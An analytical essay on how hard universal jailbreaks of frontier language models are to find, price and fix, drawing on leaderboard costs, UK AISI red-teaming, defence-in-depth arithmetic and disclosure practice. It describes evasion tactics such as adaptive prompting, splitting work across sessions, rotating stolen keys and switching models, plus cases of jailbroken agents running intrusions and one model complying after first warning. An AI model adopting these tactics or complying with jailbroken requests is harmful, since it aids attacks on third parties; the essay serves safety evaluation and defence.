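Both jailbreaks start at the same provisional level, though most security teams would want to hear about the critical flaw first. The scale deals with this by letting assessors raise the level. That is reasonable, but it means the level of some of the worst findings depends on the assessor's discretion, and two assessors who agree on every score may still assign different levels.

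The discoverability score can jump from 0 to the maximum overnight if a confidential jailbreak leaks, while the other three scores stay the same. A low total may therefore mean that the jailbreak isn't very dangerous, or that it is extremely dangerous but has been kept secret by the few people who know about it. UK AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 would have scored 0 for discoverability at first, because UK AISI reported it to OpenAI in confidence. Its breadth was high, but outsiders can't score its capability gain from what OpenAI has published.

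Publishing all four scores beside the level would avoid most of this confusion. Security professionals already do something similar with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10 and inspired Anthropic's scale. A CVSS score normally comes with a short code that lists its components, so a reader can see why two flaws got the same number.

The history of CVSS also suggests that many people will look only at the number. Resilient Cyber notes that organisations used CVSS scores for years to decide which flaws to fix first, even though research had found that choosing by severity alone was no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced CVSS-based deadlines for federal agencies with a method that gives more weight to circumstances, such as whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw.

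According to the newsletter, a jailbreak scale needs similar context, because a jailbroken customer service chatbot and a jailbroken agent with control of a company's servers are very different emergencies. This is a good objection if the company is worried about damage to its own systems. It matters less for the misuse that the CJS scale mainly covers, in which attackers want the model's help against somebody else. These attackers can often connect a publicly available model to whatever tools they like, so the assessor should imagine the most dangerous set-up that an attacker could realistically build.

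## How much work does it take to find a universal jailbreak?

UK AISI has broken the safeguards of every system it has tested. Since experts can nearly always jailbreak a model, how much work they needed is more informative than whether they succeeded. Anyone can get past safeguards that fail against a prompt from social media, but safeguards that take experts a day to break keep most people out, at least until somebody shares the method.

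Outsiders also find it hard to tell whether a model has been jailbroken. Shortly after Claude Fable 5's launch in June 2026, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it with a prompt, and Anthropic denied that it was a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at UK AISI, Xander Davies complains that jailbreaking looks very easy on social media and very hard in some companies' papers.

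### Measuring effort in hours

Davies compares models by how long his team takes to break them, which he admits is a rough measure. He says one model took about ten minutes and another, released six months later, took more than seven hours. This matches the fortyfold difference in UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

The team broke the first model in ten minutes with a public attack it already knew, so that figure leaves out the time someone else spent inventing the attack. This is fair in one sense, since a criminal could have used the same attack. But the time needed to break a model then depends on what attackers already know as well as on how strong the safeguards are. If someone published a working method for the model that took seven hours, breaking it could take ten minutes too.

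The time also depends on what the attacker wants. On one model, Davies and his team took about five hours to find a jailbreak for a narrow category of biological requests that the developer had worked especially hard to block, and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Among the latest models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. Davies's team had been doing this work for two years, so we can't tell from these figures how long a newcomer would take.

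### How did FAR.AI put a price on a jailbreak?

A price in dollars depends less on who does the testing. For FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard, Timm and colleagues ran the same attacks in July 2026 on four leading models: Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5.

These were the same 1,000 random and 500 expert-chosen combinations of known techniques tried earlier on GPT-5.5. One experienced red-teamer chose the expert set from combinations that tend to work in practice and didn't tailor it to any particular model.

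The researchers had 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Trying every attack on every request would have cost too much, so they tested in three stages. An attack first had to get harmful answers to at least four of eight requests in an area, and then to at least 12 of 24 new ones. Attacks that passed both stages were tested on all 72 requests in the area, and the researchers called an attack universal if it succeeded on at least 54 of them (75%). The first stage would rarely have eliminated a good attack, since one with a true success rate of 75% would pass it about 97% of the time.

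| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Estimated at over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Estimated at over $14,000 |

Skill greatly reduced the number of tries needed on the two weaker models. Someone choosing attacks at random would need about 16 tries on average to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5, and about 56 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the expert's list, one or two tries would usually be enough. The expert's attacks were also more likely to work in three or more areas. They mostly succeeded in the same areas as the random ones, so the expert seems to have exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently instead of discovering new ones.

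The researchers calculated the $58 and $278 averages by dividing what they spent on each model by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. These averages imply that the whole random search cost about $3,700 for Grok 4.5 and $5,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But an attacker may need only one jailbreak and would stop after finding it.

Timm and colleagues therefore also modelled an attacker who works through the list one attack at a time, trying each on eight requests and dropping it if it fails on more than half. The attacker tests the promising ones on about a hundred requests to check that they are reliable. The estimate also corrects for jailbreaks that are minor variations on one another, since an attacker is less likely to find one of ten versions of the same idea than one of ten different ideas.

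For cyber requests on Grok 4.5, this method gives a price of $206. The price rises to $954 if the attacker skips the quick check and tests every attack thoroughly. FAR.AI's launch announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), instead uses the simple average, $24. The highest price is about forty times the lowest, for the same model and the same attacks. The models ranked in the same order under all the settings the researchers tried, so the prices are much better for ranking models than for estimating what a criminal would pay.

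The cost figures also cover only the fees for using the model. An attacker would have to build a toolkit like FAR.AI's or get one from someone else, and might lose several accounts.

Finding a jailbreak that was universal in at least one area cost $58 on average, and the random search found none that was universal in biology. The launch announcement overstates this result by claiming that $58 was enough to develop an attack that drew harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every area tested.

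### Is every universal jailbreak equally serious?

FAR.AI's count gives all jailbreaks the same weight, so a developer that does badly on the leaderboard could reasonably object that some are much more severe than others. Under the 75% rule, an attack could fail on the 18 most dangerous requests in an area and still count as universal. The chemical requests ranged from warfare agents to corrosive substances. The researchers avoided filling their test with worst-case scenarios, partly because safeguards may recognise those more easily.

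A company that focused mostly on blocking a few catastrophic requests could therefore score poorly while still blocking the requests that worried it most. Davies found a gap between five hours and ten minutes within a single model, which suggests that companies do concentrate their defences this way.

Timm and colleagues also didn't check whether the answers were accurate or how much they would help an attacker. They argue that recent models lose little ability when jailbroken, and that the differences between the four models are too large for inaccurate answers to explain. This is a good defence of the ranking, but we can't tell from the count of 63 universal jailbreaks how much help they would give an attacker, or whether any of them would have helped someone make a weapon.

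The count may also be too low because the automated judges missed some harmful answers. The random search found no universal biological jailbreak for any of the four models, but the judges missed a third of the biological answers that humans had labeled harmful. If they missed answers at that rate for every attack, a jailbreak that worked on every biological request would have scored about 67% and failed the 75% test. The result therefore may not mean that developers defend biology most carefully.

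The misses can't have been that evenly spread, because the expert's attacks produced ten universal biological jailbreaks on an older model, Grok 4.3. Even so, finding no universal jailbreaks in biology is weaker evidence of good safeguards than finding none in cyber, where the judges missed only 11% of the harmful answers.

### What does it mean to find none?

The leaderboard's result for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is an achievement, because the same 1,500 attacks produced hundreds of universal jailbreaks on the other two models. In the first stage, the researchers also ran Fable 5 and Sol on a lower reasoning setting than the other two, which should have made them slightly easier to break, if anything.

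The $14,000 figure is harder to interpret because it assumes an attacker who chooses attacks at random. By the rule of three, up to about one random attack in 333 could still be universal, so this attacker would need at least 333 tries on average. FAR.AI calculates that this would cost at least $14,200 in each area.

FAR.AI gives the same $14,200 figure for every model and area in which it found no universal jailbreak, including Grok 4.5 in biology. The figure therefore reflects how much testing the researchers did. Fable 5 might have resisted ten times as many attacks or failed on the next one.

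It is also a limit on the average cost, although Timm and colleagues describe it as the least an attacker would have to spend. If exactly one attack in 333 were universal, about one attacker in ten would be lucky enough to find one within the first 35 tries, for roughly a tenth of the average cost.

More importantly, the price applies only to people who search at random using FAR.AI's list of techniques. If a skilled red-teamer charging $200 an hour could break the same model in eight hours by another method, the jailbreak would cost $1,600. FAR.AI acknowledges in its announcement that the result "is not a certificate of safety".

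Attackers who don't mind which model they use have little reason to pay $14,000. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* points out that someone blocked by one model will probably try another, so everyone's security depends partly on the least secure models that are capable enough to be dangerous.

### Why could UK AISI break GPT-5.6 within hours?

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, but UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of its testing. The two organisations tested the safeguards in very different ways.

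OpenAI strengthened the system between rounds in response to UK AISI's reports. OpenAI says the jailbreaks often took only hours to develop. By launch, it had worked to reproduce and block the ones UK AISI had reported, though UK AISI expected more to be found.

| | FAR.AI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 1,500 fixed combinations of known techniques | Jailbreaks developed against this system |
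| Inside information | None | Exact policy wording, classifier labels and the safety reasoner's chain of thought |
| Type of task | A single request, sometimes with a scripted follow-up | Included long tasks with many steps |
| Time of testing | The week after launch | Several rounds, with fixes in between |
| Universal cyber jailbreaks | None | Some in every round |

FAR.AI tried 1,500 ready-made attacks, while UK AISI developed new ones and could see how the safeguards were responding. Both results can easily be true, because a developer can train its classifiers to recognise well-known techniques and most of their combinations, yet still leave a gap that an expert can find by watching which layer reacts to each attempt.

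Attacks that adapt to the model's responses are probably a large part of the explanation. FAR.AI left them out because searching against a live model is expensive, but it acknowledges that they can work especially well on the strongest systems, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The methods it excluded include an automated technique that UK AISI announced in February 2026, which generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

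Automated attacks on Anthropic's models show a similar pattern. In *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), an earlier version of Franco's study, most of the successes came from attacks that kept revising their prompts. FAR.AI's fixed attacks produced no universal jailbreak on either of these models. (The study counted successes on individual requests, so it doesn't show that any of its prompts was universal.)

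UK AISI's inside information must have helped too, but we don't know how much. We could find out by giving two equally skilled teams the same task and only one of them inside information.

A report that no universal jailbreak was found therefore needs to describe the search. FAR.AI's result is good evidence that a person who copies and combines techniques from the internet won't find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI's result is good evidence that a determined expert team with inside information would have found one before launch, and might well succeed again.

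### Are universal jailbreaks getting harder to find?

Universal jailbreaks are harder to find than they were in early 2025, at least for the best-defended models. FAR.AI attributes the strength of those models' defences to more than a year of work on layered safeguards. Anthropic introduced its classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced several layers of defence with ChatGPT Agent two months later.

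It is less clear that expert effort has kept rising since then. UK AISI spent about ten hours on GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and six on GPT-5.5 in April, and by July it was often breaking GPT-5.6 within hours. A second fortyfold increase after the one Davies described would have raised the time to about 280 hours.

These times don't show that OpenAI's safeguards got weaker. UK AISI's experts had more practice with each successive model, and for GPT-5.6 they also had extensive inside information. The February jailbreak also didn't work on every request. Attackers and defenders may also have been improving at about the same rate, which would keep the hours flat even as the safeguards got much better. Davies expects something like this. He says his team has responded to each improvement in defences with more sophisticated attacks, and that developers are a long way from preventing jailbreaks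 by dedicated attackers.

A safety standard that requires a model to withstand, say, 20 hours of expert attack would become stricter every year as the experts improved, even if its wording never changed. That may be desirable, since real attackers improve too, but it makes models tested a year apart hard to compare. Retesting the older model with the newer methods would help separate changes in the safeguards from changes in the attackers.

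### Do more capable models resist better?

Davies has seen little evidence that greater intelligence alone protects models from jailbreaks, although some people used to hope that a sufficiently intelligent model would recognise attempts to manipulate it. In a competition that UK AISI ran with Gray Swan, models with higher scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, tended to resist attacks better, but the improvement was modest. The fortyfold difference between his two models was far larger, and he attributes it to deliberate work by developers, such as adding classifiers and training models to resist attacks.

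FAR.AI's comparison of two Grok models also suggests that newer models don't automatically resist jailbreaks better. Grok 4.5 had no universal biological jailbreaks, while Grok 4.3 had ten when the expert chose the attacks. But in the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more, and the random search found more of them overall.

A more capable model can also be more willing to help an attacker. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat two earlier Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5, on every cyber evaluation in the card. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without its extra production safeguards, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison, which leaves more of them for the classifiers around the model to block. Opus 5.5 was also the most willing to help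 with legitimate security work, so Anthropic may simply have changed the threshold at which the model refuses.

Open-weight models are the clearest example of models becoming more capable without becoming much harder to jailbreak. Davies reports far less progress in protecting them than in protecting closed models, because attackers can alter the model itself and remove any guardrails. An open-weight model could become as capable as today's closed models and still take only minutes to jailbreak.

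### How do the newest models compare?

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, seems harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI calls it "significantly more robust", including on longer tasks, based on its own tests and on internal and external red-teaming. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra failed to refuse about a fifth as often as Sol, an improvement OpenAI credits to new training techniques.

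An attacker can ignore the methods that no longer work and concentrate on the few that do, so a fivefold drop in failed refusals doesn't mean that a jailbreak takes five times as much work to find. OpenAI's automated search still found some methods that worked on Astra.

GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. It had a perfect refusal rate in SecureBio's DNA-screening test, and Mowshowitz noted a drop in jailbreak resistance during its development, but neither finding measures how many hours an expert would need to find a universal jailbreak.

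Anthropic reported in September that the cyber safeguards on Opus 5.5 were about as robust as those on Claude Fable 5.1, and that it had "not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak". This is a narrower claim than having found no universal jailbreak. Critical is the top level of Anthropic's draft severity scale, on which a jailbreak scores lower if only trusted testers know about it. A method that an expert team found and kept private could therefore work on many requests and still be rated below critical.

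Anthropic has also made Opus 5.5 harder to jailbreak by blocking more requests. It is temporarily using a wider safety margin while it tries to reduce how many harmless requests its classifiers block by mistake. Almost any developer could raise the price of a jailbreak this way, so a fair comparison between two models would include how often each one blocks legitimate users. FAR.AI's prices don't account for this.

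Claude Fable 5.2 came out on November 9. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong cyber and biological safeguards so that anyone can use it. Organisations must apply for access to Mythos. A jailbreak that defeated all of Fable's extra safeguards without making the model less capable would therefore give an anonymous user much of what Anthropic reserves for vetted researchers. As the underlying model improves, attackers have more reason to spend a week or a month looking for such a jailbreak.

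Future AGI's *Breaking Gemini (Defender's View)* reports that Google has screened Gemini 4 Argon in real time since the model became generally available to developers on October 13. FAR.AI had recommended independent filters on requests and answers as one way to block the kinds of attack that worked on Gemini 3.1 Pro. If Google's screening covers the same areas, a universal jailbreak for Gemini 4 could cost far more than the $278 that FAR.AI calculated for the older model in July.

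## Why can a single successful prompt matter?

A universal jailbreak can take an expert team hours or days to find, but someone only has to find it once. The harm depends on how much of a real attack the prompt covers and what else the attacker needs.

### Why isn't a high blocking rate enough?

On OpenAI's deliberately difficult test set, GPT-5.6's monitoring caught 80.6% of the cyber items it should have flagged and 94.8% of the biology items. It therefore missed about one in five cyber items and one in nineteen biology items.

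OpenAI built the set from synthetic examples, borderline production traffic, and conversations that its investigators wanted the system to catch. Recall is an average over that fixed set, but an attacker can phrase requests in ways the set doesn't include.

Suppose the bookshop tries out two chatbots that each keep the ending secret 80% of the time. The first slips at random, on one question in five. The second never slips on questions in English and always slips on questions in French, which make up a fifth of the test. The averages are identical, but a customer who notices the pattern can get every ending from the second chatbot by switching to French. (A persistent customer could wear down the first chatbot too, but would collect about four refusals for every ending, and the staff might notice.)

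OpenAI's more detailed figures suggest that its system's misses also follow a pattern. The system caught 74.9% of the cyber items by checking the prompt and 79.8% by checking the model's answer. Assuming that an item counts as caught if either check flags it, the two checks together would have caught about 95% if their misses had been unrelated. The overall figure is only 80.6%, so when the system missed a harmful answer, it had nearly always missed the prompt as well. An attacker who worked out what the missed items had in common could succeed much more often than one time in five.

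The average is still useful because most people who ask for ransomware won't spend a week looking for a prompt that gets past the system. Recall on a hard test set is a conservative estimate of how many of these people the system will stop. To judge the risk from people who do keep looking, a developer needs the worst case, which is how the system performs against the best attack anyone has found.

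### Who else can use a finished jailbreak?

Criminals already claim to trade jailbreaks. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026) describes discussions of alleged jailbreaks for several Claude models, including Claude Fable 5 within a week of its release. Sellers can lie, so an offer is weak evidence that a jailbreak works.

Services built on jailbroken models are better evidence. Google found that Xanthorox, an underground service that claimed to have its own model, relied on jailbroken commercial ones. In August, the security company ThreatDown linked Kriminal.ai, a subscription chatbot marketed to cybercriminals, to a jailbroken Grok. Todd reports in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* that the site has five price tiers and appears in Google's search results. In *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, the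 journalist Mascellino (2026) reports that a Russian-speaking hacker built a commercial attack tool on jailbroken Claude models.

Customers of these services don't need to know how to jailbreak anything. But if all of a seller's customers depend on one method, a developer who blocks it cuts them all off until the seller finds another.

### How does a jailbreak change a ten-step attack?

An attacker looking for a jailbreak needs only one prompt that works, so the defender has to cover every way of asking. A task with many steps can reverse this advantage, because the attacker has to succeed at every step and the defender may need to stop only one.

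Suppose an attack has ten steps and the attacker needs the model's help with all of them. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the whole attack succeeds with probability p¹⁰. That is about 0.1% if each step has a 50% chance of success, and about 60% if each has a 95% chance. Less than doubling the success rate per step therefore makes the whole attack about 600 times more likely to succeed.

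This is the main reason to worry more about universal jailbreaks, which can raise the chances at all ten steps, than about narrow ones.

The same arithmetic is less favourable to attackers when the task is longer. A serious cyberattack could plausibly take 100 turns, and a jailbreak that worked on 95% of turns would get through all 100 only 0.6% of the time. To get through 60% of the time, it would have to work on 99.5% of turns.

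All of these figures assume that one blocked request ends the attack. In practice, the attacker can often rephrase and try again. If a block ends the attack with probability b, and the attacker otherwise keeps trying, the chance of getting past each step is

p / (p + (1 − p)b)

Raising this to the tenth power gives the chance of completing the attack:

| What a blocked request does | 50% success per try | 95% success per try |
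|---|---|---|
| Always ends the attack | 0.1% | 60% |
| Ends it half the time | 1.7% | 77% |
| Ends it one time in ten | 39% | 95% |
| Never ends it | 100% | 100% |

A long chain of steps therefore protects people only if failure costs the attacker something, such as a banned account. OpenAI's argument that needing a new jailbreak for each turn raises the attacker's cost "exponentially" is right if every block sends the attacker back to the start, since someone with a 50% chance per step would need about a thousand attempts at the whole attack. An attacker who could resume from the blocked step would need only twenty tries on average. (OpenAI also expects repeated jailbreaking to make the model worse at the task, which would raise the cost in either case.)

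Assuming that steps are independent can make the predicted success rate too low or too high. Suppose half of an attacker's jailbreaks work on every step and the other half work on none. Each step succeeds 50% of the time on average, but so does the whole attack, which is about 500 times as often as the formula predicts. The prediction can be too high when blocked requests draw attention to an account and lead to stricter limits, which make later steps harder.

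Some attackers also need the model for only part of the work. If each step has a 50% chance of success, someone who can do seven of the ten steps alone needs only three successes and will get them 12.5% of the time. Others can take a blocked step to a different model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a platform for life-science researchers that automatically sent a competitor's model requests that Claude would refuse. Some of these requests were about making a virus more dangerous.

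### What else does an attacker need?

A jailbreak may add nothing to what is in a library if it unlocks only textbook material, but it does add something if it reveals an unknown software flaw. Public availability is also a less convincing reason to dismiss a jailbreak when the model works as an agent. Instructions for searching a network for passwords may be public, but an attacker still benefits from a model that will do the searching all night.

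Real harm also takes skill, materials and time. Anthropic found a group in northern Yemen using Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group already had the hardware and expertise, and used Claude in place of software engineers. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but some got through, partly because the group hid what the software was for and split the work across sessions. The group's test firing of a guided rocket appears to have failed.

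Within hours, the group returned to ask Claude what had gone wrong. Physical obstacles give less protection if a model can help people work through them. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, argues that extremists' capability has historically limited mass-casualty attacks more than their motivation has, and that models can now guide inexperienced people through technical problems. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* makes a milder prediction, that AI will mostly reinforce existing trends, such as attacks by lone individuals, without creating entirely new forms of terrorism.

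That an attacker still needs materials is therefore a good reply when a jailbreak gives a novice a few answers about a biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI similarly says it is "less concerned" about one biological response getting past one layer of safeguards, because it believes an attacker would need repeated, tailored help. The reply is much weaker when a jailbreak provides that help throughout a project, and weaker still in cybersecurity, where the main materials are a computer and an internet connection.

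A jailbreak can't give a model an ability it lacks. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra couldn't carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets by themselves. That limits what an attacker can gain by jailbreaking those two models, but a newer model may not have the same limit.

### Do the other safeguards still hold?

Account monitoring is a good defense against jailbreaks that need many tries from one account, but a weaker defense against a method that rarely fails and produces innocent-looking answers. It does nothing if the attacker runs an open-weight model on their own computers, since there is no account to ban.

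Attackers with accounts can also get around bans. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the platform for life-science researchers in May 2026, the operator regained access within days. A French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political organisations for a month using stolen API keys, the credentials that let software use a company's models. The hacktivist rotated the keys so the traffic blended in with the real owners' traffic. Anthropic eventually caught both, but it can't report on any attackers it didn't detect.

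The broadest reply is OpenAI's case for defence in depth. "Severe harm requires a chain of successful steps", the company writes, and it places barriers throughout the chain so that an attacker who completes one step is stopped at a later one. Layering can greatly reduce the number of malicious requests that succeed. If three layers each miss 10% of these requests and their misses are unrelated, only 0.1% get past all three. But if all three miss the same requests, 10% still get through.

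OpenAI tries to avoid shared weaknesses by training the model's biological refusals separately from its classifiers. But the recall figures suggest that two checks within one system can miss nearly the same cyber items. UK AISI's universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 are stronger evidence against relying on the chain of safeguards, because some of them let the model complete long exploit-development tasks. OpenAI doesn't say whether account bans were active in those tests, so a ban might still have stopped a real attacker.

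Defence in depth works well against narrow jailbreaks and methods that defeat only one layer. If a method defeats every technical layer at once, the only remaining protections are account enforcement and any obstacles outside the model.

Safeguards can also reduce the harm from misuse that they fail to prevent. Anthropic found that a researcher had used Claude for weeks to plan experiments that could adapt bird flu to mammals. Its classifiers blocked such work on stronger models, so the researcher used only two weaker ones, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that their help was mainly clerical. The company also found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because Fable 5 was available for less than three months of the period studied.

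### What have criminals and armed groups done with jailbroken models?

The clearest example of one jailbreak covering a long task comes from Malbear Labs, a security research group that found an attacker's unprotected working directory online. *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the attacker ran an agent on DeepSeek Flash with a jailbreak prompt about 78,000 characters long. The agent spent more than two weeks attacking a telecoms company and 13 organisations that used its data centre and cloud services. Malbear recovered more than 70 session transcripts and found no refusals in them.

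The model did most of the hands-on work. The operator chose the targets, put three machines off-limits and otherwise sent messages as short as "Go on". When security software blocked one of its tools, the model wrote a replacement without being told to. The hacking itself was fairly ordinary. The model got in through a flaw that Cisco had fixed in August, exploited two others catalogued in 2013 and 2020, and reported reaching patient records in a database that still had its default password.

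Malbear doesn't say in its post whether it checked the agent's claims with the victims, or whether all 13 organisations were breached. DeepSeek's models may also have been easy to jailbreak, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro was when FAR.AI tested it. The case is good evidence that one prompt can keep working through a long attack, but not that it would do so on a well-defended model.

A hacker used Claude in an attack on the Mexican government. Researchers at the security company Gambit said that Claude first warned the user about malicious intent but later complied, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026). Anthropic banned the accounts and confirmed that the hacker had kept probing until a jailbreak worked.

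Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest* (2026) reports that one operator compromised nine government agencies between late December and mid-February. The operator's 1,088 prompts led the AI to execute 5,317 commands, nearly five per prompt. Researchers recovered this record from the attacker's servers, so it is firmer evidence than an espionage case that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 without technical evidence that outsiders could check. The counts show how much work the model did, but not whether the operator could have done it alone.

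Extensive automation doesn't guarantee a big result. Trend Micro's *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona* describes a low-skilled Russian speaker who jailbroke Google's Gemini and used it for fraud, password cracking and running his servers. The jailbreak persisted across sessions, and he used 73 API keys that were probably stolen. The company's *Six Minutes to Compromise*, based on more than 200 of his session logs, reports that he did only 11% of the work himself.

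Even so, the company found that he had cracked 29 website administrator accounts, broken into at least one company and emptied at least one cryptocurrency wallet. He also had about 17,000 followers on Telegram, but he started the channel in 2021, more than four years before he began using AI for it. Gemini probably saved him a lot of work without making him much more successful as a criminal.

The evidence about armed groups comes mostly from interviews. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, held 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group. According to a summary of her findings in HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, foreign operatives gave commanders laptops and taught them to prompt and jailbreak models. One session reportedly had 30 to 50 participants. ASIS International, an association of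 security professionals, adds that factions set up AI teams of five to 20 people.

Former members said AI helped the group make more powerful explosives and coordinate attacks better with smaller units. They also described switching accounts when a platform blocked one, and asking their trainers for help when a model refused. Juelich didn't measure how much AI improved the group's abilities or claim that it enabled attacks the group couldn't otherwise have carried out. Some requests were for general information and might not have needed a jailbreak. Juelich also didn't test whether the group's methods would work on the latest safeguards, but her study is strong evidence that jailbreaking skills can spread through an organisation even if its members didn't discover them.

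### When is one prompt serious?

A single prompt is most serious when it works on nearly every step of a harmful task, the model is capable of doing that task, and the attacker couldn't get similar help elsewhere. The danger also increases if the prompt rarely fails or if other people can use it without understanding it. In cybersecurity, an attacker may need little besides such a prompt to carry out the task.

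A jailbreak can be serious even if it covers few steps of an attack. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) warn in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that narrow jailbreaks in high-risk areas are still dangerous, citing the alleged jailbreak that led to Fable 5's withdrawal. Their warning holds when the attacker is already an expert. If a competent group can manage nine steps and the model supplies the tenth, the barriers at the other nine no longer matter much.

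One successful prompt is trivial if the answer is wrong or easy to find elsewhere. It also matters little if it helps a novice with only one step, the novice can't do the other steps without a new jailbreak for each, and failed attempts set them back. The same narrow jailbreak deserves more attention if the novice can keep trying without setbacks or buy a subscription from someone who has already solved the problem.

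## Can a reported jailbreak be fixed, and who can check the fix?

The developer of a closed model can usually block a jailbreak once it knows exactly how the method works. Blocking similar methods is much harder, and outsiders can rarely check whether a fix has worked.

### What does a fix involve?

OpenAI describes its routine for GPT-5.6 as "reproduce, mitigate and retest". Reproducing a jailbreak can be hard because a company may offer one model in several versions and modes, through its own website or inside other companies' products. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws. Most asked only for the model's name or left the other details to a free-text box.

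A developer can also fail to reproduce a real jailbreak by chance. If a method works on 5% of tries, a developer who tries it ten times has a 60% chance of never seeing it work. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommends that reports about harmful outputs state how often those outputs appear, so the developer could work out how many tries to make.

The developer can then retrain the model to refuse, train a classifier on examples of the attack, rewrite the policy that a monitor enforces, or fix a bug that let text through. Anthropic chose a classifier after the report that led to Claude Fable 5 going offline, and says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. One advantage of a classifier is that the developer can replace it without altering the model that customers use.

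Retesting also takes more tries than people might expect. If a jailbreak used to work 10% of the time, it would fail ten times in a row 35% of the time even if the fix did nothing. It takes 29 straight failures to get that chance below 5%.

Finally, the developer should measure how many legitimate requests the fix blocks, since anyone can stop a jailbreak by blocking everything that looks like it. If a coding assistant gets a million harmless requests a day, a fix that raises the share it wrongly blocks from 0.1% to 0.3% would block 2,000 more of them every day.

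The trade-off can also go the other way, with fewer wrong refusals but more unsafe answers. In OpenAI's biology tests, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly refused 1.1% of harmless requests, down from 8.3% for GPT-5.5, but gave unsafe answers to 5.7% of the most severe requests, up from 4.2%. These figures cover only the model's own refusals. OpenAI also published the share of harmful items that the monitoring system around the model caught, but not the share of harmless items it blocked, so outsiders can't tell how much the company's fixes hinder ordinary users.

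### Blocking one method or a whole class

Suppose a customer gets the bookshop's chatbot to give away endings by asking in French. If the shop blocks questions in French, the next customer can ask in Italian. The shop could instead check every answer for the murderer's name, which would stop many translation tricks. A customer might still get the chatbot to describe the murderer without naming them.

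A programmer can often remove a software flaw by correcting a few lines of code. Anthropic points out that jailbreaks are generally harder to find and patch. One reason is that models and classifiers learn from examples where to draw the line between allowed and forbidden requests. Adding examples of a reported attack moves the line near that attack, but may not move it near a different one. So although OpenAI cut one jailbreak's CyberGym score to 0%, that result is little evidence of protection against attacks that work differently.

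To find out how far a fix extends, someone has to test it on variants that the developer didn't use to build it. Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, allows for this in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated August 2026. It plans to give developers representative examples of a flaw but may hold back some attack prompts to check the fix later. Suppose Transluce shares ten prompts and keeps ten. If the fix blocks all ten shared prompts but only three of the others, it works mostly on the examples the developer was given.

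### What happened after UK AISI broke GPT-5.5?

OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards after UK AISI reported its universal jailbreak, but a configuration issue kept the institute from verifying the final version. The institute has given the same account, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI doesn't explain what the issue was.

OpenAI also reported that the final launch configuration blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from its other external campaigns. This doesn't confirm that the fix worked, because it covers only the jailbreaks that those campaigns found. OpenAI doesn't say whether UK AISI's method was among them, or whether its own staff replayed that method on the final version.

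OpenAI had also been using those campaigns to adjust the safeguards and to help confirm that later configurations resisted "previously observed jailbreak strategies". It had blocked all of the serious ones by launch, which shows that it had dealt with problems it knew about. UK AISI would probably have adapted its attack to the new safeguards, as a determined criminal would.

If one tester gets the bookshop's chatbot to reveal endings by asking in French, retrying the other testers' tricks won't show whether the shop has fixed that problem, though it could show that the shop's repairs tend to work. The same is true of OpenAI's updates. OpenAI had good reason to try UK AISI's jailbreak on the updated system, and the updates may well have stopped it, but OpenAI has published no test result showing that they did.

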